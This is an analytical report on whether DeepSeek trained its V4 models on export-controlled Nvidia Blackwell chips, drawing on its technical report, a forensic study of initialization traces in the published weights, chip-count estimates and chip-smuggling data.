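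DeepSeek's April comparison is also out of date, because the American models in it have all had stronger successors since. DeepSeek's own models have changed too. The official V4-Flash overtook the much larger V4-Pro preview at agentic work, which involves many-step tasks with software tools. By late October DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash, which CometAPI's *deepseek Blog* (2026) compared with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

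#### Distillation inside DeepSeek

The technical report has a long passage on how DeepSeek distilled its own models into V4. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then trained V4 to imitate them. The method requires the teacher's probability for every possible next token, from a vocabulary of about 128,000, and DeepSeek computed these from the teachers' internal states. It could not have got those states from Claude through an ordinary account, so the passage is not an admission that it distilled Claude. DeepSeek may still have trained the specialists on Claude's answers, because it does not say where it got their training examples.

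### Nvidia and Huawei in the technical report

DeepSeek does not name the chips it used to train V4 or give the size or location of the cluster. For V3, it had disclosed the type and number of chips.

It does mention hardware several times, mostly in connection with kernels, the small programs that run on the chip. Engineers usually write kernels for Nvidia chips in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, or in a language that a compiler translates for those chips.

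| Subject of the passage | Hardware mentioned | Training or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data between experts while the chips calculate | Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend chips | Inference, including the answers a model generates during post-training |
| MegaMoE, the kernel DeepSeek published for this | CUDA | DeepSeek reports speeds for inference |
| Checking new kernels against older ones | CUDA and Nvidia's compiler | Both |
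| Replacing cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic | Nvidia | Both |
| Making the corrections to attention reproducible | Streaming multiprocessors | Training |
| Generating text with reproducible results | Streaming multiprocessors and a memory feature in Nvidia's CUDA manual | Inference |
| Testing V4 on programming tasks from DeepSeek's engineers | CUDA | Neither |

Huawei appears by name only once, in the first of these passages. DeepSeek had tested its method on Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. The method ran inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional version, and up to 1.96 times as fast in some cases. The tests show that DeepSeek's engineers had working Ascend chips, but not that they trained V4 on them.

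The passage on corrections to attention is more informative. When many streaming multiprocessors add numbers to the same total, the order varies from run to run, and so does the rounding. DeepSeek gave each multiprocessor its own running total and then combined the totals in a fixed order. The numbers were gradients, which are used to adjust the model's weights and are computed only in training. DeepSeek had therefore written training code for Nvidia chips, and it would be odd to refine that code so carefully and then train the model on other chips. But the H800 and the B200 both have streaming multiprocessors, so the passage is consistent with either.

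DeepSeek also wanted pre-training, post-training and inference to give identical results down to the last bit, which is much easier on one kind of chip. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues explain in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) that moving a model from Huawei's hardware to Nvidia's changes the order in which numbers are added, which shifts the results slightly. This is another reason to think that DeepSeek did most of the work on Nvidia chips.

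For V4, DeepSeek dropped V3's limit of four servers per token, which hints at faster connections. DeepSeek also says that for V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of bandwidth between chips is enough to support 6.1 TFLOPS of computing without delays. At that ratio, an H800 running at full FP8 speed needs about 320 gigabytes per second, far more than the network between V3's servers could carry. A B200 needs about 730, which Nvidia's fast links can supply inside a server or an NVL72 rack.

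So the new design would suit both Blackwell racks and Huawei's "supernodes", large groups of closely linked Ascend chips. It doesn't rule out the old cluster either, because chips rarely reach full speed and DeepSeek writes that it redesigned how it divides the work to keep training efficient.

#### How unusual the silence is

Ríos and colleagues examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, as of early May 2026. They found no public sign of the training hardware for more than 40% of them. They also note that DeepSeek has not disclosed any training on Ascend chips in its model cards or technical reports, though the press has often reported such training.

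DeepSeek's omission is ordinary for the field but a change from its own earlier practice. A company with a legal problem would have good reason to make that change, but so would one that had lawfully rented chips abroad and did not want to draw attention to the supplier, or one that had trained on Nvidia chips while Beijing was urging everyone to buy Huawei's.

### The forecast that DeepSeek would credit Huawei

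Contrary to the official's forecast, DeepSeek did not claim at the release or in its technical report that it had trained the model on Huawei chips. The English version of its announcement does not mention chips. DeepSeek did mention Huawei's Ascend 950 at the release, as Baptista reports, but the mention concerned the price of using V4-Pro, not training.

Hours after the release, Huawei said that V4 would run on its Ascend 950 supernodes and that its chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to Baptista. He adds that DeepSeek did not say whether it had trained V4 on Nvidia chips. The South China Morning Post described Huawei's announcement as about inference.

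Even if Huawei's chips did all of V4-Flash's pre-training, the most generous reading of its claim, that would be only about a fifth of the two models' total by the rule of thumb above. DeepSeek would still have needed other chips for V4-Pro, or many more Ascends than anyone has claimed.

The claim about V4-Flash is believable, at least for post-training. A research group that includes Huawei later post-trained the larger model, V4-Pro, on at least 1,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips, according to the Shenzhen city government, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The group started from weights that DeepSeek had already trained, so its work doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train the original.

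The forecast was therefore wrong about who would speak and exaggerated what they would say. This counts only slightly against the official's sources, because Reuters published the forecast two months before the release, and DeepSeek could have dropped a plan that would now look like proof of a cover-up.

The other forecast, that DeepSeek would remove signs of American chips, also looks wrong, since the technical report mentions both CUDA and Nvidia. If DeepSeek did remove anything, it was more selective than the official suggested and took out only what would distinguish Blackwell from the older chips it was known to own. An earlier draft might show such edits, but none is public. The forensic study of November 2026 looked for signs of the chips used in the model's weights, where they would be harder to remove.

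### Why 4-bit weights do not settle the matter

DeepSeek stored most of V4's weights, those of the experts, in FP4, a 4-bit format that Blackwell chips handle in hardware and Hopper chips do not. At first, this looks like evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips.

But DeepSeek added FP4 late in training. It released each model in two forms, a base model straight from pre-training and a finished model. According to the copy of the model card in Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, the base models are mainly in FP8 and only the finished models use FP4. Pre-training, which is most of the training work, was therefore in a format that DeepSeek had already used on H800s.

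During post-training, DeepSeek taught the model to tolerate the coarser numbers, a technique called quantization-aware training. For the experts' weights, each step works like this:

1. The software keeps a precise 32-bit master copy of every weight.
2. It rounds each weight to the nearest FP4 value. Leaving aside a scale factor shared by each block of 32 weights, FP4 has only eight sizes of number: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A weight of 2.7 becomes 3.
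3. It converts the rounded weight to FP8, which can store a 3 exactly.
4. The chip does its arithmetic in FP8, so the model feels the effect of the rounding and learns to work around it.
5. The software applies the corrections to the master copy.

No step needs a chip that can calculate in FP4. DeepSeek writes that it could reuse its FP8 training software "without any modification", and Hopper chips can run FP8 training.

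FP4 saves memory on older chips too, so a developer without Blackwell chips would still have a reason to use it. At one byte each, V4-Pro's weights would take up about 1,600 gigabytes, more than the 1,128 gigabytes of memory in an eight-chip H200 server. In FP4 they take up a little over 800 gigabytes, so they fit.

Other hardware besides Blackwell also supports FP4. Huawei has announced FP4 support for its Ascend 950 chips, and DeepSeek was planning to run V4 on one of them, the 950PR, according to TrendForce's *Decoding DeepSeek V4* (2026). DeepSeek also chose MXFP4, a version of the format that several chipmakers share, over Nvidia's own variant.

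Owners of other chips can convert the weights. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, a guide to running the model on Huawei's Atlas servers, uses an 8-bit version.

DeepSeek's statement that the part of V4 that selects tokens for sparse attention multiplies its numbers "entirely in FP4" is harder to explain with Hopper chips alone. Read literally, it requires a chip with FP4 arithmetic, which Hopper chips lack. DeepSeek also used "native FP4" weights, instead of simulating the format, to generate V4's answers during reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. A Hopper chip could do this by storing the weights in 4 bits and expanding them as it reads them.

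In early 2026 such a chip would most likely have been a Blackwell, since the South China Morning Post reported in April that Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT were expected only by the end of the year. Huawei may have given DeepSeek early samples, though. The passage could also describe the number format rather than the hardware, since a Hopper chip can multiply the same values in FP8. And DeepSeek could have lawfully rented a few Blackwells abroad to test its inference software. So the passage is some evidence that DeepSeek had access to FP4 hardware for part of its work, but not that it pre-trained V4 on Blackwells.

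### Early access for Huawei

AI developers normally give Nvidia and AMD access to a major model before release so that it runs well on their chips from the first day. DeepSeek had worked closely with Nvidia's engineers in the past, but it gave only Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers early access to V4.

DeepSeek's decision not to give Nvidia a head start on V4 is at least as consistent with training the model on Nvidia chips as with training it on Huawei's. The chipmakers that most needed a head start were those whose chips DeepSeek had not used to develop the model. DeepSeek's engineers had already written kernels for Nvidia chips, and Nvidia says software for running V4 on Blackwell was ready on release day, so the exclusion did Nvidia little harm.

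A company with smuggled Blackwells might also want to keep Nvidia's engineers away from its code. Ben Bajarin, a chip analyst quoted in The Standard, had a more ordinary explanation. He thought the decision was probably part of a Chinese government effort to put American hardware at a disadvantage in China.

DeepSeek was short of chips for running the model. At release it said that V4-Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", and that the price could fall sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes arrived in large numbers in the second half of the year. In August it raised its prices instead, some by as much as 1,100%. This shortage makes a very large stock of Blackwells less likely, but it doesn't rule out a hidden training cluster, since a few thousand B200s could train V4 and still be far too few to serve everyone who wanted to use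 it.

### Liang's remarks about Huawei training chips

Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors that he wanted to train DeepSeek's models on more Chinese chips. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. The timing fits the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 that Huawei designed for training.

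If the remarks are accurate, they are the best evidence about Huawei's part in V4. DeepSeek had finished every version of V4 by mid-August, so chips due in October at the earliest could not have trained any of them. Liang also had good reason to impress investors with DeepSeek's independence from American suppliers, but he apparently described that independence as a goal instead of claiming that Huawei chips had already trained V4.

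His remarks do not rule out Huawei's claim about V4-Flash, because DeepSeek could have used older Ascends for part of the job. Both his remarks and the technical report suggest that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for the rest. Neither shows whether those were the H800s that DeepSeek had owned for years, newer Hopper chips or the Blackwells that the official described.

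## Traces of Blackwell chips in the published weights

The best evidence about which Nvidia chips trained V4 comes from its weights. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published a study that matched the starting weights of both V4 models to Blackwell chips.

DePue worked from files that DeepSeek had put online in April, not from leaked documents or insiders. So he had no chance to plant evidence in the files, and anyone who doubts him can download them.

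### How a chip's design affects the starting weights

The pseudorandom numbers in an untrained model come from a generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly. PyTorch, a popular software package for building and training models, uses a generator called Philox.

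A GPU fills billions of weights quickly by dividing the job among many threads that run in parallel. Each thread has its own list of numbers, which depends on the seed and the thread's position in the order. The first thread fills the first weight, the second thread fills the second, and so on. After the last thread, the order repeats from the first.

*What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains this with the example of a team of writers filling a row of boxes. In a smaller version with 12 boxes, thread A's list begins A1, A2, A3; thread B's begins B1, B2, B3; and so on.

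| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 |
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | A4 | B4 | C4 |

Both rows use the same seed and lists, but only their first three boxes match. Someone who knew the lists and could see the filled boxes could therefore work out how many threads were used.

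On a real chip, the number of threads depends on the number of streaming multiprocessors (SMs). For a large enough job, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per SM. A Hopper chip with 132 SMs therefore uses 132 × 2,048 = 270,336 threads. Nvidia's two main types of Blackwell chip have 148 and 152 SMs, so they use more.

Boxes and threads are both numbered from zero. The number of the thread that fills a given box is the remainder when the box's number is divided by the number of threads. The last column of the table shows this remainder for box 1,000,000.

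| Chips | SMs | Threads | Thread that fills box 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (server version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | 188,992 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 90,688 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 66,112 |

In each case the thread is on the fourth number in its list, but different threads have different lists, so the box ends up with a different number.

Chips with the same number of SMs produce the same layout, so the method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100 or a B200 from a B300. It also can't identify the chip from a small table, because the first 270,336 numbers are the same on all three types, like the first three boxes in the example. But the tables in a language model are much larger. V3's token table has about 128,000 rows of 7,168 numbers, or roughly 900 million numbers. If one chip filled such a table, only about 0.03% of it would be the same on a Hopper and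 a Blackwell.

### Why traces survive training

Training adjusts most weights repeatedly but barely changes others. A language model has one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and developers often reserve extra rows for tokens they might need later. If a token never appears in the training text, the software has nothing to correct in its row, which according to Owen keeps its starting values almost exactly.

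The other weights keep only what Unemployment Labs calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. A trained weight is its starting value plus all the adjustments made during training. These adjustments usually hide the starting value of any single weight, but a faint resemblance remains across millions of weights.

Statisticians can detect a very faint resemblance between two lists of numbers if the lists are long enough. Two unrelated lists of 25 million numbers will typically show a correlation of about 0.0002, positive or negative, by chance (one divided by the square root of the list's length). A correlation of 0.01 would be invisible on a graph, but it is 50 times that size. Statisticians call the typical chance deviation one sigma, so this would be a 50-sigma result.

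### The search for the seed and the layout

DePue knew neither DeepSeek's seed nor its thread count, so he had to search for both:

1. He chose a candidate seed and thread count and computed the starting weights they would produce.
2. He measured how closely those numbers resembled the surviving traces in the published weights.
3. He repeated this for other combinations, about 6 trillion in all, and kept the best match.
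4. He tested the winning combination, without adjusting it, on weights that he had left out of the search.

The last step guards against a chance match. Anyone who tries trillions of combinations will find some that fit one set of weights by accident, but a wrong combination is unlikely to fit a second set too. DePue tested only the best-fitting combination on the second set, so the size of his search did not make an accidental match there more likely.

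#### Why 8 sigma would not be enough

Physicists usually announce a discovery at 5 sigma, a level that pure luck reaches about once in 3.5 million tries. That standard would be too weak here, because about 1.7 million wrong combinations would pass it in 6 trillion tries.

A common approximation for the best result that luck will produce in N independent tries is:

best chance match ≈ √(2 × ln N) sigma

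For 6 trillion tries, ln N (the natural logarithm of N) is about 29.4, and the formula gives 7.7 sigma. Unemployment Labs gives a figure of about 8. A more exact version of the formula gives 7.3, so DePue's threshold is slightly higher than necessary.

DePue matched six models to Blackwell chips, and the strongest result for each ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The weakest test he reports reached 20 sigma. A 20-sigma result would occur by chance less than once in 10⁸⁸ tries, so chance remains an implausible explanation even after 6 trillion attempts.

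Sigma measures only how unlikely a result would be by chance. A software bug, or other hardware with the same layout, could also produce a very high sigma. DePue's checks on models whose hardware was already known, and on real chips, are therefore more useful.

### The matches for DeepSeek and three other developers

V3, which DeepSeek says it trained on H800s, matches Hopper. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300. DePue found the same change, from matching Hopper to matching Blackwell, in models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company that develops the Ling models.

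| Developer | Earlier models that match Hopper | Newer models that match the B200 or B300 | Newer models that match the GB200 or GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 | None | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M3 | None |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | None | Ling-3.1-flash |

The six Blackwell matches may come from only five separate training runs. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, so Moonshot may have made it by giving K3 more post-training.

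DePue found that the newest models he could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. He found no Nvidia pattern at all in LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan says it trained on specialized AI chips. These results are reassuring because they show that his method does not label every recent model as Blackwell.

The match for Kimi K3 also agrees with Kratsios' accusation against Moonshot, since the GB300 is one of the two chips that fit K3's weights. According to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026), the government's account covers both purchased systems and time rented on foreign clouds. DePue's study came after the accusation, so he knew what officials had claimed, but he could not choose which layout would fit the weights at dozens of sigma.

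### Tests on known models and real chips

For 24 of the models that DePue examined, the developers had already said what hardware they used. His method agreed with them every time.

That record is good, but the sample is fairly small. A method that was wrong one time in ten would still get 24 in a row right about 8% of the time. The record is also weaker evidence if most of the 24 models were trained on Hopper chips, because always guessing Hopper would then score well. Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra is therefore one of the more useful cases. Nvidia states in its technical report that it used GB200s for one phase of training, and DePue's method found 152 SMs, the correct number for that chip.

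DePue then tried to recreate the starting weights on physical hardware. *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports the results. DePue ran ordinary PyTorch on a B300 and compared the output with 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights. The correlation was above 0.99 in 461 rows, and 445 of those matched bit for bit. An H100 did not reproduce the values. For Kimi K3, only 13 rows had survived well enough to compare, and a GB200 reproduced all of them.

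The test on V4-Flash is the strongest evidence in the study. Hundreds of rows agree to the last bit, whereas a wrong seed or thread count would have put different numbers in nearly every position. This is much easier to understand than a correlation across millions of weights, which requires the reader to trust the statistics.

DePue does not report the same test for V4-Pro, DeepSeek's larger model. The evidence matching it to the GB200 or GB300 comes from the search, the held-out weights, and the method's success on other models. That evidence is still strong, but it is less complete than the evidence for the smaller model.

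### The AMD alternative

DePue identified one other chip that could leave the same pattern, the MI300X, made by Nvidia's American competitor AMD. It normally has 304 processing units, but an operator can configure it to use only 148 or 152. DePue confirmed that an MI300X configured this way produces the same layouts as the Blackwell chips.

Nvidia and AMD chips perform one of the calculations behind the random numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes the result. Owen used this difference to tell them apart. He found 377 values in V4-Flash for which the two makers' chips would produce different results. According to Owen, the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of them and AMD's in none. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them. If AMD chips had created those weights, most of the 377 should have matched AMD's result, so this rules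 out AMD for V4-Flash.

The same test could not settle the question for the other five models, including V4-Pro, because it depends on tiny differences in individual values and so needs weights that training has left almost unchanged.

DePue considers AMD very unlikely but not impossible for V4-Pro, because DeepSeek would have had to run a whole cluster in an unusual configuration. This is slightly more plausible for V4-Pro than for MiniMax's model, since 152 is exactly half of 304, while 148 is not a natural division of the chip. But DeepSeek's technical report describes training code written for Nvidia's SMs, and the company started the smaller V4 model on Nvidia chips, so choosing AMD for the larger one would be strange.

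The United States also restricts exports of AMD's MI300X to China. If DeepSeek had used an AMD cluster, the official would have named the wrong brand, but DeepSeek would still have been using restricted American chips.

### From initialization to training

DePue's method identifies the chips that set a model's starting values. That step takes minutes at most, while training takes weeks or months. DePue writes that the match "supports, without proving," the inference that Blackwell chips also trained the model.

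It is reasonable to infer that the chips that created the starting weights also trained the model, because a developer usually launches a single program that fills the weights and then begins training on the same chips. The 24 known models also support this inference. In every case, the chips that DePue identified as the source of the starting weights matched those the developer had disclosed using for training. But companies that disclose their hardware probably have simpler arrangements than a company that is short of chips and may be combining supplies from several sources.

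Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which came out six weeks before K3, is a mixed case. It consists mostly of older weights that match Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot had apparently added a new component to an old model after it got access to newer chips. If Moonshot also used those chips to keep training the old weights, those weights would still match Hopper.

The same limit applies to the earlier R1 and V3.2. DeepSeek built both on V3's weights, so they would match Hopper whatever chips it used for the later work. The study therefore can't show when DeepSeek first got access to Blackwells, which could have been early in 2025 or shortly before the V4 run.

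The traces in V4 date from the beginning of the training run, so DeepSeek did not use Blackwells only for a little post-training at the end. DeepSeek released the V4 preview two months after the US official made the accusation, and pre-training and post-training a model as large as V4-Pro would almost certainly have taken longer than that. DeepSeek therefore probably had access to these chips before the accusation.

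DeepSeek might still have trained V4 partly on other chips. Huawei's claim that its chips did part of V4-Flash's training could be true even if the training started on Blackwell chips, since DeepSeek could have moved the model to Huawei's hardware for post-training. DeepSeek could also have used its old H800s for some of the work, though switching chips during pre-training would have made it harder to get the bit-for-bit identical results that its engineers wanted.

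DeepSeek says that one part of V4 multiplies numbers "entirely in FP4", which Hopper chips cannot do in hardware. The traces also make it more plausible that DeepSeek's description is literally true.

### How many chips V4-Pro would have needed

DePue estimates that DeepSeek needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips to train V4-Pro in two to three months, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000. He assumes that DeepSeek did the whole run on the type of chip that created the starting weights. The estimate therefore indicates only how large the cluster would have been if DeepSeek used Blackwells, and is not further evidence that it did.

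The calculation starts with the usual rule of thumb for the amount of arithmetic in pre-training:

6 × active weights × training tokens = 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

A GB200's GPU can in theory do 2,500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. DePue assumes that chips in a real cluster reach 35% of their theoretical speed, or 875 trillion operations per second. At that rate, each chip would complete about 4.6 × 10²¹ operations in two months (about 5.3 million seconds). Dividing the total number of operations by this figure gives roughly 2,100 chips, near the bottom of DePue's best estimate.

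DeepSeek actually did most of its pre-training with 8-bit numbers, which a Blackwell chip can process twice as fast. That would halve the number of chips, if DeepSeek could still reach 35% of the higher speed:

| Speed assumed | Chips for a two-month run | Chips for a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 35% of the 16-bit speed | about 2,100 | about 1,400 |
| 35% of the 8-bit speed | about 1,050 | about 700 |

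The first row is probably more realistic, judging by V3. By the same rule of thumb, pre-training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours, so each H800 averaged about 330 trillion operations per second. This is 33% of the chip's 16-bit speed but only 17% of its 8-bit speed, even though DeepSeek trained V3 mainly with 8-bit numbers. DePue did a similar check and estimated that V3 used 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek had disclosed.

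The wide range is still justified because DeepSeek has not published the length of the V4-Pro run, and the number of chips depends directly on it. At the 16-bit rate above, a three-week run would have taken about 6,000 chips. A three-month run that used the chips' 8-bit arithmetic very efficiently would have taken about 700.

DePue has little confidence in these numbers and seems to have revised them. In mid-November, Antipov relayed an estimate of about 3,000 chips for V4-Pro and about 12,000 for all five training runs. The best estimates in the published table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250. Both figures for V4-Pro are well inside DePue's range, so the difference matters little for the DeepSeek allegation.

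DePue estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 1,000 to 1,500 chips over six to eight weeks, with a range of 250 to 4,500 chips. DeepSeek probably used at least two groups of machines, because the two models match different types of chip, though it could have trained them one after the other and reused some hardware.

The hardware for V4-Pro would have cost between $140 million and $175 million at $70,000 per chip. DePue derived that price from a Wall Street Journal report on 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia, intended for use by TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. DeepSeek would have paid a different amount if it rented the chips or bought them on the black market.

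DePue's best estimate of the number of chips used for V4-Pro overlaps the 2,000 to 2,300 given in the December press reports. The overlap is weaker support than it seems, because those reports described B100s and B200s, while V4-Pro's weights match the GB200 or GB300. V4-Flash's weights do match the B200, but that model would have needed only about half as many chips.

### A poor fit with the smuggling reports

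V4-Pro's match is hard to reconcile with the account of smuggled eight-chip servers, because the GB200 and GB300 usually come in NVL72 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each. A cluster of 2,000 to 2,500 GPUs would fill 28 to 35 racks. At 1.36 tonnes each, the racks alone would weigh 38 to 48 tonnes.

V4-Flash fits the smuggling explanation better, because the B200 and B300 are used in Nvidia's eight-chip servers. But many ordinary data centers outside China also have these servers, so the match is equally consistent with renting servers there.

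DeepSeek could have had smuggled B200 servers in China and rented GB200 racks abroad. In that case, The Information's sources and the US official could both have been describing a real cluster that did only part of the work on V4. Smugglers might instead have moved whole racks into China, or DeepSeek might have rented all of its Blackwells.

The match for V4-Pro makes it more likely that DeepSeek rented the chips, because a foreign data center could buy and install NVL72 racks normally.

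The weights do not show where the chips were, who owned them, or whether anyone had a license for them. A B300 in Inner Mongolia produces exactly the same numbers from the same seed as a B300 in Malaysia. DePue states in his report that his findings do not establish the location of the chips, how the developers got access to them, or whether anyone violated export controls. The study therefore supports the official's claim about Blackwell chips but leaves the claim about Inner Mongolia as uncertain as it was in February.

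### The forecast that DeepSeek would remove signs of US chips

The official's forecast already looked doubtful because DeepSeek's technical report mentions Nvidia software. The weights, which DeepSeek published for anyone to download, are stronger evidence against the forecast because they contained a sign that distinguishes Blackwell from the older Nvidia chips DeepSeek was known to own.

DeepSeek may have tried to hide its use of Blackwells and overlooked this trace. DePue published his method almost seven months after the V4 preview, so the company had little reason to expect that anyone would examine the weights this way. Or it may not have tried to hide anything, which would make sense if it had rented the chips legally. The trace doesn't show which explanation is right.

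The forecast had made the main allegation hard to test, but DePue's study largely removes that problem. He found a positive sign of Blackwell chips in material that DeepSeek had released, apparently without knowing what it would reveal. This is better evidence than anything the company might have chosen to say about its hardware.

### Overstatement and independent checks

In a post on X, reproduced in PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), DePue wrote that he had "conclusive forensic evidence" that four Chinese labs had built their newest models on Blackwell chips. In his report, he was more cautious about inferring from evidence of how a model was initialized that it was also trained on those chips. PC Format described the evidence as circumstantial.

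If other researchers can reproduce the bit-for-bit test, it is fair to call the evidence "conclusive" that Blackwell chips created V4-Flash's starting weights, but not that DeepSeek trained all of V4 on such chips.

Some press coverage also skipped this step. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called the evidence strong and said it showed that the developers had used the chips for training. Owen points out that TechCrunch did the same. Their conclusion is probably right, but it depends on the assumption that DeepSeek trained the models on the same chips that created the starting weights.

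Readers have some reason for caution because DePue used to work for OpenAI, which competes with DeepSeek and had accused it of copying American models. But his argument depends less on trust than the official's claim, which came from an unnamed person. He published his code and samples of the weights on GitHub, so other researchers can repeat some of the experiments.

Antipov wrote on 16 November that nobody had independently confirmed all the findings. By early December, neither a full replication nor a detailed technical rebuttal seems to have appeared. The lack of a rebuttal after three weeks is only mildly reassuring, since few people have both the expertise and a reason to work on the problem.

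The test on V4-Flash should be easy to repeat, because it requires only the published weights, the recovered seed and a few hours on a rented B300. If a B300 did not reproduce the rows, or an H100 did, the central finding would no longer hold. For V4-Pro, the most useful new test would be to run the recovered seed on a GB200 and look for rows that match exactly. If enough of them survive, the same comparison of Nvidia and AMD arithmetic could also show whether AMD chips remain a possibility.

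## Trade records, court cases and data centers

V4's weights identify a type of chip but not the country it was in. Customs data, court files, loan documents and satellite images are better evidence of location, but nearly all of them concern smuggling into China in general. They can show whether DeepSeek could have obtained smuggled Blackwells, but only a record that names DeepSeek or leads to it through a supplier could show that it did.

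### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured by its speed with 8-bit numbers. Epoch's totals imply that it counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s.

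Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI estimated the flow at each point separately and combined the results.

To estimate how many chips were diverted from legal channels, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and investigative journalism in 2024 and 2025, leaving out shipments known to have failed. The allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of the H100-equivalents: a US prosecution over servers made by Supermicro (141,000) and Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under US investigation (111,000). Bloomberg had reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treated the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted.

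Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived. It counted between half and all of the Supermicro servers and allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. It also raised the total because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. Its central assumption was that journalists and investigators had detected about 25% of smuggling, with a possible range of 10% to 80%.

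This detection rate is the main uncertainty. Suppose that 150,000 of the H100-equivalents in the allegations really reached China. The total would then be:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain input. Its median estimate for diversion was about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the simple table comes close. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. The group based its guess partly on its estimates of the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

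It estimated resale by multiplying the number of black-market vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. It assumed 20 to 200 vendors in 2025, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then raised the total somewhat because some buyers arrange their own smuggling, which gave a median of about 700,000. Journalists can find the vendors fairly easily because, as Epoch AI notes, selling these chips is not illegal inside China.

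The estimates for diversion and resale agree fairly well, but both depend on press investigations and may count some of the same chips. Epoch AI's result is also close to earlier ones from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk. The three results are not fully independent, however, because Epoch AI modeled its resale method on CNAS's work and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure.

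DeepSeek would have needed only a tiny part of this flow. DePue's best estimate for V4-Pro is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, or roughly 5,000 to 6,300 H100-equivalents, which is under 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. Epoch AI also thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, so DeepSeek could probably have found enough of them in China.

But the same is true of any Chinese company with the money, and none of the cases in Epoch AI's list names DeepSeek. The estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it can't show whether DeepSeek smuggled its Blackwells or rented them.

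### SemiAnalysis and the trade statistics

Nanos and colleagues wrote on 4 December 2026 that data from the research firm SemiAnalysis show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. If these were all B200s in eight-chip servers, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 840,000 of them, or 2.1 million H100-equivalents, which is above the top of Epoch AI's range. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because SemiAnalysis' figure presumably includes most of 2026, and older chips provide less computing power per watt.

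SemiAnalysis reserves much of its data for subscribers, but Nanos and colleagues based part of their argument on public trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports shipping to China.

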